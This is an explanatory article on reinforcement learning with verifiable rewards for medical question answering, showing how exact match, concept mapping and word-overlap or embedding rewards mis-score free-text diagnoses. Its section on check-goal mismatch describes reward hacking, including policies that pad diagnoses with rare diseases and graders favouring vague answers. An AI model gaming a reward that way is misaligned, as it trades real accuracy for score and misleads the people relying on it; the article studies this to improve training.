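# Why rule-based accuracy rewards are unreliable for open-ended medical answers

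## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one. Developers first train the model to predict text from an enormous collection, then train it further to make its answers useful. Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods for this later phase. The model answers a question, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that highly rewarded answers become more probable. Researchers call the model that generates the answers the policy.

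Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding answers that an automatic check marks as right. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model, which developers train on people's preferences between answers. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe by Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. The method became famous a few months later with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of what goes wrong with the checks.

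### One training step

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train a small model on MedQA-USMLE, a set of questions from professional medical board exams. One question in the paper describes a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has had burning on urination for a day. She has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The options for the best treatment are (A) ampicillin, (B) ceftriaxone, (C) ciprofloxacin, (D) doxycycline, (E) nitrofurantoin and (F) none of these. The dataset stores the letter E as the reference answer.

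The policy answers the question several times. Because it samples its tokens at random, the answers differ, and some end in the wrong letter. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of their model trained only with reinforcement learning. The prompt includes an instruction to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the final answer between another.

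A rule checker, a fixed program that contains no language model, then finds the answer tags, extracts the text between them and compares it with the reference answer. In *Med-RLVR*, a correct letter earns 1, a wrong letter earns 0, and a response without valid tags earns −1. The checker compares only the final letter, so the reasoning the policy wrote before it doesn't affect the match, whether or not that reasoning is sound.

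The training algorithm then turns these rewards into instructions for the update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, introduced, compares each answer with the others in its group. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

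or in words, the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers to the question about the pregnant woman end in E. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer in the 16 had been correct, its advantage would have been about +3.87. Rare successes therefore count for a lot. The scale of the reward, on the other hand, drops out: paying 10 for a correct answer would give the same advantages as paying 1.

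Finally, the algorithm updates the policy. For each sampled answer, it computes the ratio of the answer's probability under the new parameters to its probability under the old ones. It raises this ratio when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. To keep the update small, clipping removes any gain from pushing the ratio outside a set range, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, which is an earlier copy of the policy. The process then repeats with new questions.

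Older work, including *Tulu 3* and *Med-RLVR*, used Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a second network to predict future reward and judges each answer against that prediction. The preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that this network is usually about as large as the policy itself, so it adds substantial memory and computation. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Medical work still uses GRPO. For example, *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard GRPO objective to answers sampled from the medical model being trained.

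Some properties of this loop matter a great deal once the answers get longer than a letter.

The whole answer receives a single score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls this an outcome-level reward. The last token receives the score for the complete response, and every earlier token receives zero. GRPO then assigns the same advantage to every token. If the rule checks only the drug, a response with the right drug and a dangerous dose is reinforced for both.

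When all answers in a group receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them, because every reward equals the average. This happens when a question is very easy, or so hard that no sampled answer passes. Chen and colleagues describe the second case as the cold-start problem of training by reinforcement learning alone. To address it, they add an answer from a stronger source to the group for as long as it outscores every answer the policy produces. An overly strict check can have the same effect as a hard question, because correct answers that all fail receive the same reward as wrong ones.

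In this loop, the policy learns what is right or wrong only from the check. *DeepSeekMath* points out that training methods in general depend entirely on the reward signal to make tokens more or less likely, although nobody can guarantee that the signal is reliable on complex tasks.

### Why a fixed rule was attractive

Rule-based rewards are appealing largely because training requires grading so many answers. Each training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers. That is too many for people to grade by hand, and grading them with a second large model would mean running that model millions of times.

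In mathematics and programming, a simple program can check the answer. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, *Tulu 3* compares the last number in the response with the stored answer. For programming problems, Guo and colleagues run the policy's code against a fixed set of tests. The check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. It also needs no human labels beyond the reference answers, which often exist already. This made exams a convenient way to extend the method to medicine. The training set of MedQA-USMLE alone has 10,178 questions, each with the letter of the correct option.

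The other attraction was that a fixed rule seemed hard to cheat. Guo and colleagues kept learned reward models out of their reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during large training runs, and because retraining the reward model to keep up costs a lot of computing power. A string comparison has no taste for confident prose that a policy could play on. Gupta and Joshi note that an earlier training method, PRIME, went as far as calling exact match unhackable. (Exact match is the rule that accepts an answer only if its text, after some tidying of case and punctuation, equals the reference answer; a looser form accepts any answer that contains it.)

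*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, says these rewards are hard to game when the program measures the goal itself. For code, passing a good set of tests comes close to what people want. The guide adds that open-ended helpfulness mostly offers no such check. Guo and colleagues (2025) likewise named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is difficult to build. Where they had no reliable signal, they used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

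### Letters, numbers and free text

Medical answers fall on both sides of this limit. *Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained one model on many types of medical question, sorts the answers by format into option letters, numeric values and open text.

In the pregnant woman's question, the answer to be checked is an option letter. The list of options gives the policy the treatments to choose from and reduces every possible response to one of six letters, so the checker needs no medical knowledge.

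For a calculated number, take a worked example from *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a paper on evaluating automatic judges in biomedicine. A man of 71 has an adjusted body weight of 52.35 kg and a serum creatinine of 1.42 mg/dL. How well do his kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product in the blood? The Cockcroft-Gault formula for men gives

$$\frac{(140 - 71) \times 52.35}{72 \times 1.42} \approx 35.33 \text{ mL/min}$$

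Here a rule has to allow for rounding. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a test of 55 common medical calculations, accepts a result within 5% of the reference answer for laboratory values, physical measurements and dosage conversions. For this patient, that tolerance would allow any answer from about 33.6 to 37.1. The test requires an exact match for dates and for point scores such as the HEART score, which adds up points for a patient's age, heart tracing and other findings. People choose the tolerance, but a program can then apply it without further judgement.

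If the question about the same pregnant woman is "How should she be treated?", with no options listed, the policy answers in free text, but the stored answer is still one word. The policy may reply "nitrofurantoin" or "Macrobid", a brand name for the same drug. It may write a paragraph that names the drug, the dose and the length of the course, and advises a urine culture. It may also propose cefalexin, another antibiotic that doctors commonly use for this infection in pregnancy but that the exam did not list. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call open-ended questions, such as those asking for a diagnosis or a treatment plan, the most common task in real clinical settings.

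### When the check and the goal disagree

A check can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct answer that the check rejects. If the reference answer is "nitrofurantoin" and the policy writes "Macrobid", exact match returns 0, and a good answer gets the same reward as a harmful one. If any other answer in the group passes, the rejected answer has a negative advantage and the update makes it less likely. A false positive is a wrong answer that the check accepts. Under the looser form of exact match, the reply "Nitrofurantoin is unsafe for her, so give ciprofloxacin" earns full credit because it contains the reference answer, even though doctors generally avoid ciprofloxacin in pregnancy. Both terms refer here to the check on the answer, not to a medical test on the patient.

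Gupta and Joshi define two error rates for the check. Let $r^*$ be the reward that the designers intend and $\tilde{r}$ the reward that the check returns. The false positive rate is $P(\tilde{r}=1 \mid r^*=0)$, the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false negative rate is $P(\tilde{r}=0 \mid r^*=1)$, the share of correct answers that fail. They add that the designers must decide what $r^*$ rewards. A policy that picks E by a lucky guess has answered correctly if the designers care only about the final letter, but the same response is a false positive if they want valid clinical reasoning. With six options, blind guessing would produce such a false positive about one time in six.

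The returned reward $\tilde{r}$ is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for a quality that the training run cannot measure directly. Even when the comparison is faultless, the reward can differ from that quality. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of the calculation test above, argues that the test's questions mainly check whether a model remembers formulas and can do decimal arithmetic, rather than whether it can reason clinically.

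Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values all three rooms of a house equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. This standard is demanding because a single such pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training never finds it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as training that produces a policy with less true reward than the one it started from.

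Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a clinical example in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, for which they trained a model to propose diagnoses for pathology cases. They describe policies that add rare diseases to every case to earn an occasional point, and a grader that favours diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. Their grader was a language model that judged whether an answer deserved credit, not a string-matching rule. The pattern does not depend on the type of grader. The check accepts some answers that a doctor would not, and training makes such answers more common.

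Much medical work avoids the difficulty by using closed-ended questions. Hua and colleagues list several studies that train on such questions and verify the answer directly, and *Med-RLVR* acknowledges that multiple choice does not represent tasks such as free-text answers, reports or conversations with patients. Other work applies the same rule to open text. In *Med-U1*, for example, the reward still comes from comparing the words of the answer with those of the reference answer. Exact match was designed for letters and numbers, and when researchers measure how well it grades a diagnosis or a piece of advice, they find it unreliable. Much recent work has therefore moved to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for each question. How flawed the simple rule is, and whether its replacements do better, depends first on how often a correct medical answer fails to match the stored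 one.

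## Matching an answer against a reference string

A rule-based checker can make errors when it extracts the answer, normalizes the text, or compares the result with the reference, often for reasons unrelated to medicine.

### Extraction, normalisation and comparison

Answers are easiest to extract when they stand between tags, and *Med-RLVR* penalises responses without them. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), a study of training models to answer biomedical questions from retrieved documents, does the same. Its reward subtracts 0.5 when the answer tag is missing and 0.3 when the answer has fewer than 50 characters, but more than half of the base score comes from exact match. The answer "myocardial infarction", which has 21 characters, could therefore match its reference perfectly and still lose 0.3.

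Without tags, the program has to search the whole response and can match the wrong text. *MedAstra* (2026), a paper on answering spoken medical questions, warns that a parser looking for the letter of an exam answer may pick one up from the question or the reasoning. The paper's original evaluator searched for the text "CORRECT", so it also counted "INCORRECT" as a success. Fixing the bug did not correct the earlier scores, which cannot be recalculated without the original outputs. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that changing only the extraction method shifts scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

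Normalisation removes differences that should not count. A common routine, from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, converts text to lower case and deletes punctuation, articles and extra spaces. It turns "The Myocardial Infarction." into "myocardial infarction" but leaves "heart attack" unchanged, so the two still do not match. Formatting alone can also cause a checker to reject a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on input that it was supposed to handle.

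Papers use "exact match" both for a strict rule, where the response must equal the reference, and for a looser one, where it need only contain the reference, so their figures are hard to compare. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a search for the reference anywhere in the response. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (Tanna and Jindal, 2026) defines it as reproducing the reference verbatim, but reports an exact match score of 0.700 and a token F1 of 0.202 for one of its models. Token F1 measures how many words two texts share and equals 1 whenever they are identical, so its average cannot be lower than the share of verbatim matches. If both scores compare the same texts, the 0.700 must come from a looser rule than the one the paper defines.

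### One reference, four answers

Suppose a man has chest pain and a raised troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), and the reference answer is "myocardial infarction". The table shows how four answers score under three rules. The last rule also accepts two aliases, "MI" and "heart attack", wherever they appear as whole words.

| Answer | Is it right? | Equality | Containment | Containment with aliases |
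|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heart attack" | yes | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| "acute MI" | yes | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| "NSTEMI" | depends on the ECG | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| "not myocardial infarction but pericarditis" | no | rejects | accepts | accepts |

The equality check rejects all four answers, although only the last is wrong. The containment check accepts only that wrong answer. If the four answers formed a GRPO group scored by containment, the update would reinforce the incorrect diagnosis of pericarditis.

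NSTEMI stands for non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a heart attack without a particular change on the electrocardiogram. If the policy writes the name out in full, its answer contains the reference string and passes, but if it writes only the abbreviation, the answer fails.

Containment is still preferable to equality because policies often answer in sentences, and equality rejects "The most likely diagnosis is myocardial infarction". Adding aliases lets the checker accept more correct answers, but short aliases can cause false matches. If the checker looks for "mi" anywhere in the lower-cased text, it also accepts "anemia" and "vomiting". It accepts "NSTEMI", a type of myocardial infarction, only because the word ends in those letters. Whole-word matching prevents the two false matches but also rejects "NSTEMI".

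*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) contains 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. Its evaluator checks answers for keywords such as "denies" or "resolved" rather than for a complete reference answer. The first version matched substrings and the next matched whole words, but the second still gave credit to replies such as "insufficient information in the notes" because they contained some of the expected keywords. After Stinard added a filter for non-answers, the measured accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 without access to the records fell from about 50% to 21.8%.

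Even the final version can give an answer credit for a single matching word. When the reference describes a condition as currently active, the answer "NOT FOUND IN CURRENT RECORDS" earns credit for the word "current". One baseline contained no language model and nearly always returned "No relevant knowledge graph edges found". It scored 99.1% on questions about negation because of the word "No", and 0% on all other questions.

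A checker could detect negation to some extent. Stinard's system uses 122 trigger phrases, such as "no evidence of" and "ruled out", to label statements in clinical notes. On 189 statements labelled by a physician, 98% of the system's "absent" labels were correct, but only half of its "possible" labels were. A rule of this kind would probably catch "not myocardial infarction" but would be less reliable on an answer that hedges between two diagnoses. It would also be a small language-processing system with its own error rate, rather than the simple string comparison that made rule-based rewards attractive.

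### Why correct answers fail to match

Most mismatches in medicine come from differences in wording. If the reference is "myocardial infarction", the synonym "heart attack" and the abbreviation "MI" both fail to match. Many diseases named after people also have a descriptive name, and some of the older names have fallen out of use. "Wegener's granulomatosis" is now called "granulomatosis with polyangiitis", and neither name contains the other. Word order alone can defeat both exact and substring matching, as with "type 2 diabetes mellitus" and "diabetes mellitus type 2". Differences between British and American spelling also cause mismatches, as do answers in another language, such as "infarctus du myocarde". For such reasons, *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of whether models can check their own answers about medical images, used a language model instead of string matching to compare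 each answer with the reference.

Correct numerical answers can fail to match because they are written differently from the reference. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), which is not about medicine, lists correct answers that share no word with the reference after tokenisation: "56,000" for "56000", "1,472 kilometres" for "1472 km", and "Second" for "2". In a medical example from Zhang and colleagues' *Med-U1*, the reference gives the ratio of fetal to placental weight as about 6:1, and the model's output was "6:01". Medical answers may also use different units. The creatinine value of 1.42 mg/dL in the earlier kidney example equals 126 µmol/L, and many European laboratories use µmol/L.

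Programmers can fix such errors one at a time. According to *AutoVerifier* (2026), a paper on improving these checkers, libraries like Math-Verify already combine extractors, parsers, normalisers, numeric tolerances and tests for symbolic equivalence, and checkers for scientific questions add unit conversion. But people have to extend the coverage by hand. AutoVerifier tries to speed this up by recording recurring errors and adding code to fix them once the fix has passed a test on earlier cases. It leaves the rest to a language model.

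The level of detail is a different sort of problem, because the two texts really do mean different things. Is "NSTEMI" a correct answer when the reference is "myocardial infarction"? Is "myocardial infarction" correct when the reference is "NSTEMI"? Published grading rules, most of them written as instructions for model judges, contradict each other:

- *MeDxAgent* (2026), a system in which several models consult on a diagnosis, accepts a more specific answer than the reference but not a broader one.
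- RareArena, a benchmark of rare diseases, does the opposite. As Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, describe its scale, some broader diagnoses earn partial credit and narrower ones earn none.
- Zhan and colleagues themselves give 0.85 in both directions, as long as the underlying disease is the same.
- *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) accepts a broad category against an unspecified form within it, and rejects two different subtypes.
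- *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) accepts a broader category only if it is still clinically useful. When the reference joins two diagnoses with a phrase such as "complicated by", it requires both.

None of these policies is obviously wrong. When a patient's ECG shows ST elevation, doctors need to reopen the blocked artery urgently, so the subtype changes the treatment and "NSTEMI" would be a serious error. But "myocardial infarction" may be specific enough for an exam question about why someone has chest pain. The reference string doesn't record which situation applies, so better normalisation can't recover that information.

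### How often the rule is wrong

The best-known measurement on medical answers comes from HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model that Chen, Cai and colleagues trained on exam questions rewritten without their answer options. They had to check free-text answers both when searching for good reasoning examples and later during reinforcement learning. They compared three automatic methods with human checks of 200 scoring decisions.

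| Method | Right in stage 1 | Right in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (containment) | 70.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters | above 90% overall | above 90% overall |

The percentages ending in .5 are possible only if each stage had its own 200 decisions. In that case, exact match was wrong 59 times in the search stage and 51 times in the reinforcement learning stage, while GPT-4o was wrong 7 and 11 times, respectively. The small judge was Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on 20,000 scored examples.

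With a sample of 200, the uncertainty is about six percentage points either way, far less than the gap of 20 to 26 points between the rule and GPT-4o. The conditions also favoured the rule, because it was the looser form of exact match and GPT-4o had already removed questions whose answer might be ambiguous or not unique. One of the remaining questions asks what caused a 51-year-old man's enlarged, weakly pumping heart, and the reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia". A policy that writes "long-standing SVT" would fail under the rule, even though the two answers mean the same thing.

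The published figures do not separate the errors by direction, and this limits what anyone can conclude from them. If $\pi$ is the share of sampled answers that are really correct, $\rho^-$ the false negative rate and $\rho^+$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \pi\rho^- - (1-\pi)\rho^+$$

Suppose that all the errors in the search stage were false negatives. Exact match would then have rejected 59% of the correct answers if half of all answers were correct, and 37% if 80% were. Any false positives would lower these figures. Chen, Cai and colleagues attribute the errors to the many aliases in medicine, which would produce false negatives, but a rule that searches for the reference anywhere in the response can also produce false positives.

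Stinard reports both false rejections and false acceptances. Stinard, a physician who built both the benchmark and the system under test, rated 240 answers from ClinicalBench without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The keyword evaluator agreed with these ratings in 54.2% of cases, wrongly rejecting 97 answers (40.4%) and wrongly accepting 13 (5.4%). Stinard traces 63% of the false rejections to mistakes in the reference answers, leaving about 36, or 15% of all the answers, attributable to the matching rule. On a pilot set of 30 answers, a model judge agreed with the physician in 56.7% of cases and the keyword evaluator did so in 46.7%, a difference of three answers. The model judge's large advantage in HuatuoGPT-o1 may therefore depend on having short and mostly correct references.

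One has to turn to mathematics for a larger sample. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. They graded the answers with the checker from the training method PRIME, which is more capable than a string comparison because it recognises many equivalent formulas. It rejected about 226,000 answers that had the required format. Two language models then reviewed these, and Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both models approved it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. People examined 200 of these 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one.

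The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers. Xu and colleagues generated about a million answers, and fewer than a tenth of them were wrongly rejected. For medicine, the causes of these errors matter more than their rate. The most common cause was natural language in either the reference or the answer, followed by formatting and then notation. A diagnosis, unlike most mathematical answers, usually consists entirely of words. The general-science results that Gupta and Joshi collect are consistent with this, since rule checkers recognise a much smaller share of correct answers there than in mathematics.

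Xu and colleagues also tested whether correcting the rule's wrong rejections improves training. They trained TinyV, a small judge model with 1.5 billion parameters, and ran it only on answers the rule had rejected. This added about 6% to the resources needed for training. With the corrected reward, the model Qwen2.5-7B reached 68.68% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check, compared with 58.64% under the rule alone. Its average over four tests rose from 51.82% to 54.46%.

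Nearly all of that average gain comes from HardVerify-Math. On the other three tests the changes were +1.0, +0.8 and −1.2 points. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues used a language model to grade HardVerify-Math but kept the rule checker for the others, and a rule checker gives no credit for answers in forms it doesn't recognise. The rule was also known to fail on the training questions, so TinyV would probably help less on a typical dataset. TinyV can only overturn rejections, so it doesn't correct false positives such as the negated heart attack.

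### Why longer alias lists help only in part

Synonyms are easier to handle in medicine than in most fields, because librarians and clinicians have spent decades collecting them. The US National Library of Medicine maintains the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which gives each medical concept an identifier and lists its names. "Heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" share one identifier. UMLS includes SNOMED CT, a terminology that many health services use to code patient records, which also attaches several names to each concept. A checker can replace the terms in the answer and the reference with identifiers and compare those.

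Tanna and Jindal built such a reward. A program called scispaCy finds the concepts in the answer and in the reference, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{2\,|C_{\text{answer}} \cap C_{\text{reference}}|}{|C_{\text{answer}}| + |C_{\text{reference}}|}$$

where each $C$ is a set of identifiers. "Heart attack" now scores 1, as it should. But UMLS has separate concepts for acute myocardial infarction and NSTEMI. If the program picks the most specific concept, "acute MI" and "NSTEMI" both score 0. "Not myocardial infarction but pericarditis" mentions two concepts, one of which is in the reference, and scores 0.67. The wrong diagnosis beats two better ones again.

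Mapping words to concepts also adds errors. On a labelled clinical sample, 78% of the concepts scispaCy assigned were correct, and it found 67% of the concepts it should have found. When Tanna and Jindal trained a small model with the UMLS reward and a small penalty for repetition, its exact match score was 0.592, below the 0.680 it reached by imitating the reference answers. Combining the UMLS reward with a model judge gave 0.700, but the difference from imitation was not statistically significant. They still consider the concepts useful because identifiers distinguish "penicillin G" from "ceftriaxone", while a model judge might accept a fluent answer that names the wrong antibiotic.

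UMLS also doesn't list every name for a disease. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) measures how often models change a diagnosis when the patient insists on a different one, so it has to decide whether two names mean the same disease. On MedQA questions, UMLS settled between 81% and 92% of the comparisons for every model except GPT-5.6 Luna, for which it settled 71%. The rest included unlisted names. Comparing those as plain text would have counted rewordings as changes of diagnosis. For GPT-5.6 Luna, this would have raised the apparent rate of change by 4.5 points on MedQA and 22.2 points on DiagnosisArena, another diagnostic test, so the error caused by missing names can vary widely between question sets.

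Some terminologies also record which diseases are subtypes of others. A checker could use these links to credit broader or narrower answers, but it would need a limit. *LABEL* (2026), a study of what models know about drugs, uses a disease hierarchy called MONDO with 32,134 terms. The term "disease or disorder" has 31,582 descendants, so without a limit the word "disease" would count as naming almost any illness. The researchers dropped every parent term with more than 400 descendants. This cut-off is a judgement about usefulness, much like the tolerance for a calculated value, but the same cut-off has to serve every branch of medicine.

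Zhan and colleagues tested how much a terminology adds to a model judge. Their check against three disease terminologies can raise the judge's score but never lower it. On 100 pairs of names from ORDO, a terminology of rare diseases, the check reduced GPT-4.1-mini's average error from 0.169 to 0.017. A large improvement was to be expected, because ORDO supplied both the test pairs and part of the check. Even so, the check gave credit to two of the ten pairs of distinct disorders from the same small group. The judge alone had correctly scored both pairs 0.

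They then tried 139 pairs with labels that at least one physician had supported. The error fell only from 0.334 to 0.321, and exact agreement with the labels stayed at 46.0%. These pairs are harder than average because Zhan and colleagues had drawn them from those on which several judges disagreed most. The list of names helped very little on these pairs, where a judge most needs help.

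## Scoring answers by word overlap or embedding similarity

A reward can also give partial credit by measuring how similar an answer is to the reference. A near miss then scores higher than nonsense, so a group of answers that all fail exact match can still produce a learning signal. These similarity measures take little compute, and nobody has to list synonyms for them. Most come from machine translation and summarisation, where researchers needed a quick way to compare a system's output with a human-written text.

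### Counting shared words

IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to evaluate translations. It measures precision, the share of the answer's words (and of its sequences of two, three and four words) that also occur in the reference. On precision alone, a single well-chosen word would get full marks, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty. For an answer of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words, the penalty is

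$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \geq r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

BLEU-1 counts only single words. ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004 for evaluating summaries, puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. Rewards usually use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For single words, this is ROUGE-1 F1, which is essentially the token F1 from the previous section. ROUGE-L replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest sequence of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even with gaps between them.

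Suppose the question is about a chest X-ray and the reference answer is "no evidence of pneumothorax". (A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse.) The opposite answer, "evidence of pneumothorax", contains three of the reference's four words and no others, so its precision is 1, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.86. Its brevity penalty is $e^{-1/3}$, or 0.72.

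| Answer | Is it right? | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "evidence of pneumothorax" | no, the opposite | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| "no evidence of pneumonia" | no, another condition | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "no pneumothorax" | yes | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| "lungs fully expanded" | yes, in effect | 0 | 0 |

Both measures score the two wrong answers higher than the two right ones. If these four answers formed a GRPO group with ROUGE-1 as the reward, their advantages would be +0.86, +0.54, +0.29 and −1.70. The update would reinforce the answer stating the opposite finding most strongly and discourage the correct answer that the lungs are fully expanded.

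Counting shared words gives "no" the same weight as "of", but in medicine a single short word, such as a negation or the side of the body, often decides the meaning. Dropping common words before counting, a standard step in text processing, can make this worse. Many lists of words to drop include "no", and without it the opposite finding would score a perfect 1. BLEU was also designed to be averaged over a whole test set, preferably with several reference translations for each sentence, but a training run applies it to one short answer and one reference at a time.

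### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Programs usually compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A reward can use this number directly, or accept every answer whose similarity exceeds a threshold, say 0.8.

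BERTScore, from 2019, uses one embedding per token instead of one for the whole text. It matches each token in the answer to the most similar token in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision. The recall is the same average computed by matching each reference token to the most similar answer token, and F1 again combines the two. Because the network computes each token's embedding in context, "heart attack" can get credit for matching "myocardial infarction" even though the two phrases share no words.

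Two texts can be similar in this sense and still contradict each other. Networks learn embeddings largely from the contexts in which words appear, and "left" and "right" appear in much the same contexts, so their embeddings tend to be similar. Negation can also have little effect on the score. In the earlier example of the opposite finding, if each of the three shared words matches its counterpart with an illustrative similarity of 0.95, and the best match for the "no" in the reference is 0.6, then precision is 0.95, recall is 0.86 and BERTScore is 0.90.

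Because contradictions can score high and paraphrases can score lower than they should, there may be no threshold that separates them. According to *Breaking Reward Collapse* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the usual range of scores also varies by task and model. A threshold that works on one dataset may therefore not work on another.

### Training on overlap scores in Med-U1

In *Med-U1*, Zhang and colleagues tried several of these measures as rewards for free-text answers. They used 10,000 questions from the HuatuoGPT-o1 dataset, which was built from exam questions. The reference answers range from a few characters to more than 400, and many are complete sentences.

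BLEU failed as a training reward. On the question about the weights of the fetus and the placenta, the answer "6:01" scored 0.01, mainly because the reference is a sentence of 20 words. Even "6:1", without the stray zero, would have a brevity penalty of $e^{-19}$, about six billionths. The policy tended to put short facts between its answer tags, and BLEU gave such answers scores near zero whether they were right or wrong. Training collapsed once the policy failed to find answers with a higher reward. Zhang and colleagues don't analyse the mechanism further, but the likely explanation is that when all eight sampled answers to a question score close to zero, the differences among their scores carry little information about which answers are correct.

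They then compared three other rewards: ROUGE-L, a word-level measure that they call exact match, and the average of the two. They converted each score back to a binary reward, giving an answer +1 if it scored above a threshold (40 out of 100 for ROUGE-L, 70 for exact match, 50 for the average) and −1 otherwise. This removes most of the partial credit and also sets a minimum answer length. If all $n$ words of an answer appear in order in a reference of $m$ words, its ROUGE-L F1 is $2n/(n+m)$, which reaches 0.4 only when $n$ is at least a quarter of $m$. For the 20-word sentence about the placenta, no answer shorter than five words can pass.

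The table gives the results for the model with 3 billion parameters.

| Reward in training | ROUGE-L | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.22 | 52.87 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.32 | 61.46 |
| Exact match | 24.06 | 61.75 |
| Average of both | 39.69 | 69.80 |

As in Tanna and Jindal's results, "exact match" can't mean a verbatim match here, because the average score is higher than the average word overlap. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as continuous, and it probably measures something like the share of matching words.

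The averaged reward looks best, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that exact match alone made the policy overfit to a small group of short references. But each column reports a metric that at least one run optimised directly. A policy can raise its ROUGE-L by learning to match the references' sentence length and style, and we can't tell from the table whether a gain came from that or from learning medicine.

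Zhang and colleagues' results for other models give good reason to doubt that the scores track medical ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.52 on exact match, well below the untrained 3-billion-parameter model's 52.87. But on MEDiQ, a set of multiple-choice questions graded by the letter chosen, DeepSeek-R1 answered 78.91% correctly and the small model 53.12%. HuatuoGPT-o1, whose developers built the free-text dataset, scored only 21.92 on exact match. Zhang and colleagues attribute their own high exact match scores mainly to the format reward, which taught the policy to put its answer precisely between the tags.

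### Reward collapse in ARMed

Liu and colleagues trained ARMed, a model with 3 billion parameters, to answer questions about medical images. Their reward is a weighted sum of word overlap (the average of BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1), with a weight of 0.4, semantic similarity (a mixture of BERTScore and cosine similarity), also 0.4, and correct formatting, 0.2.

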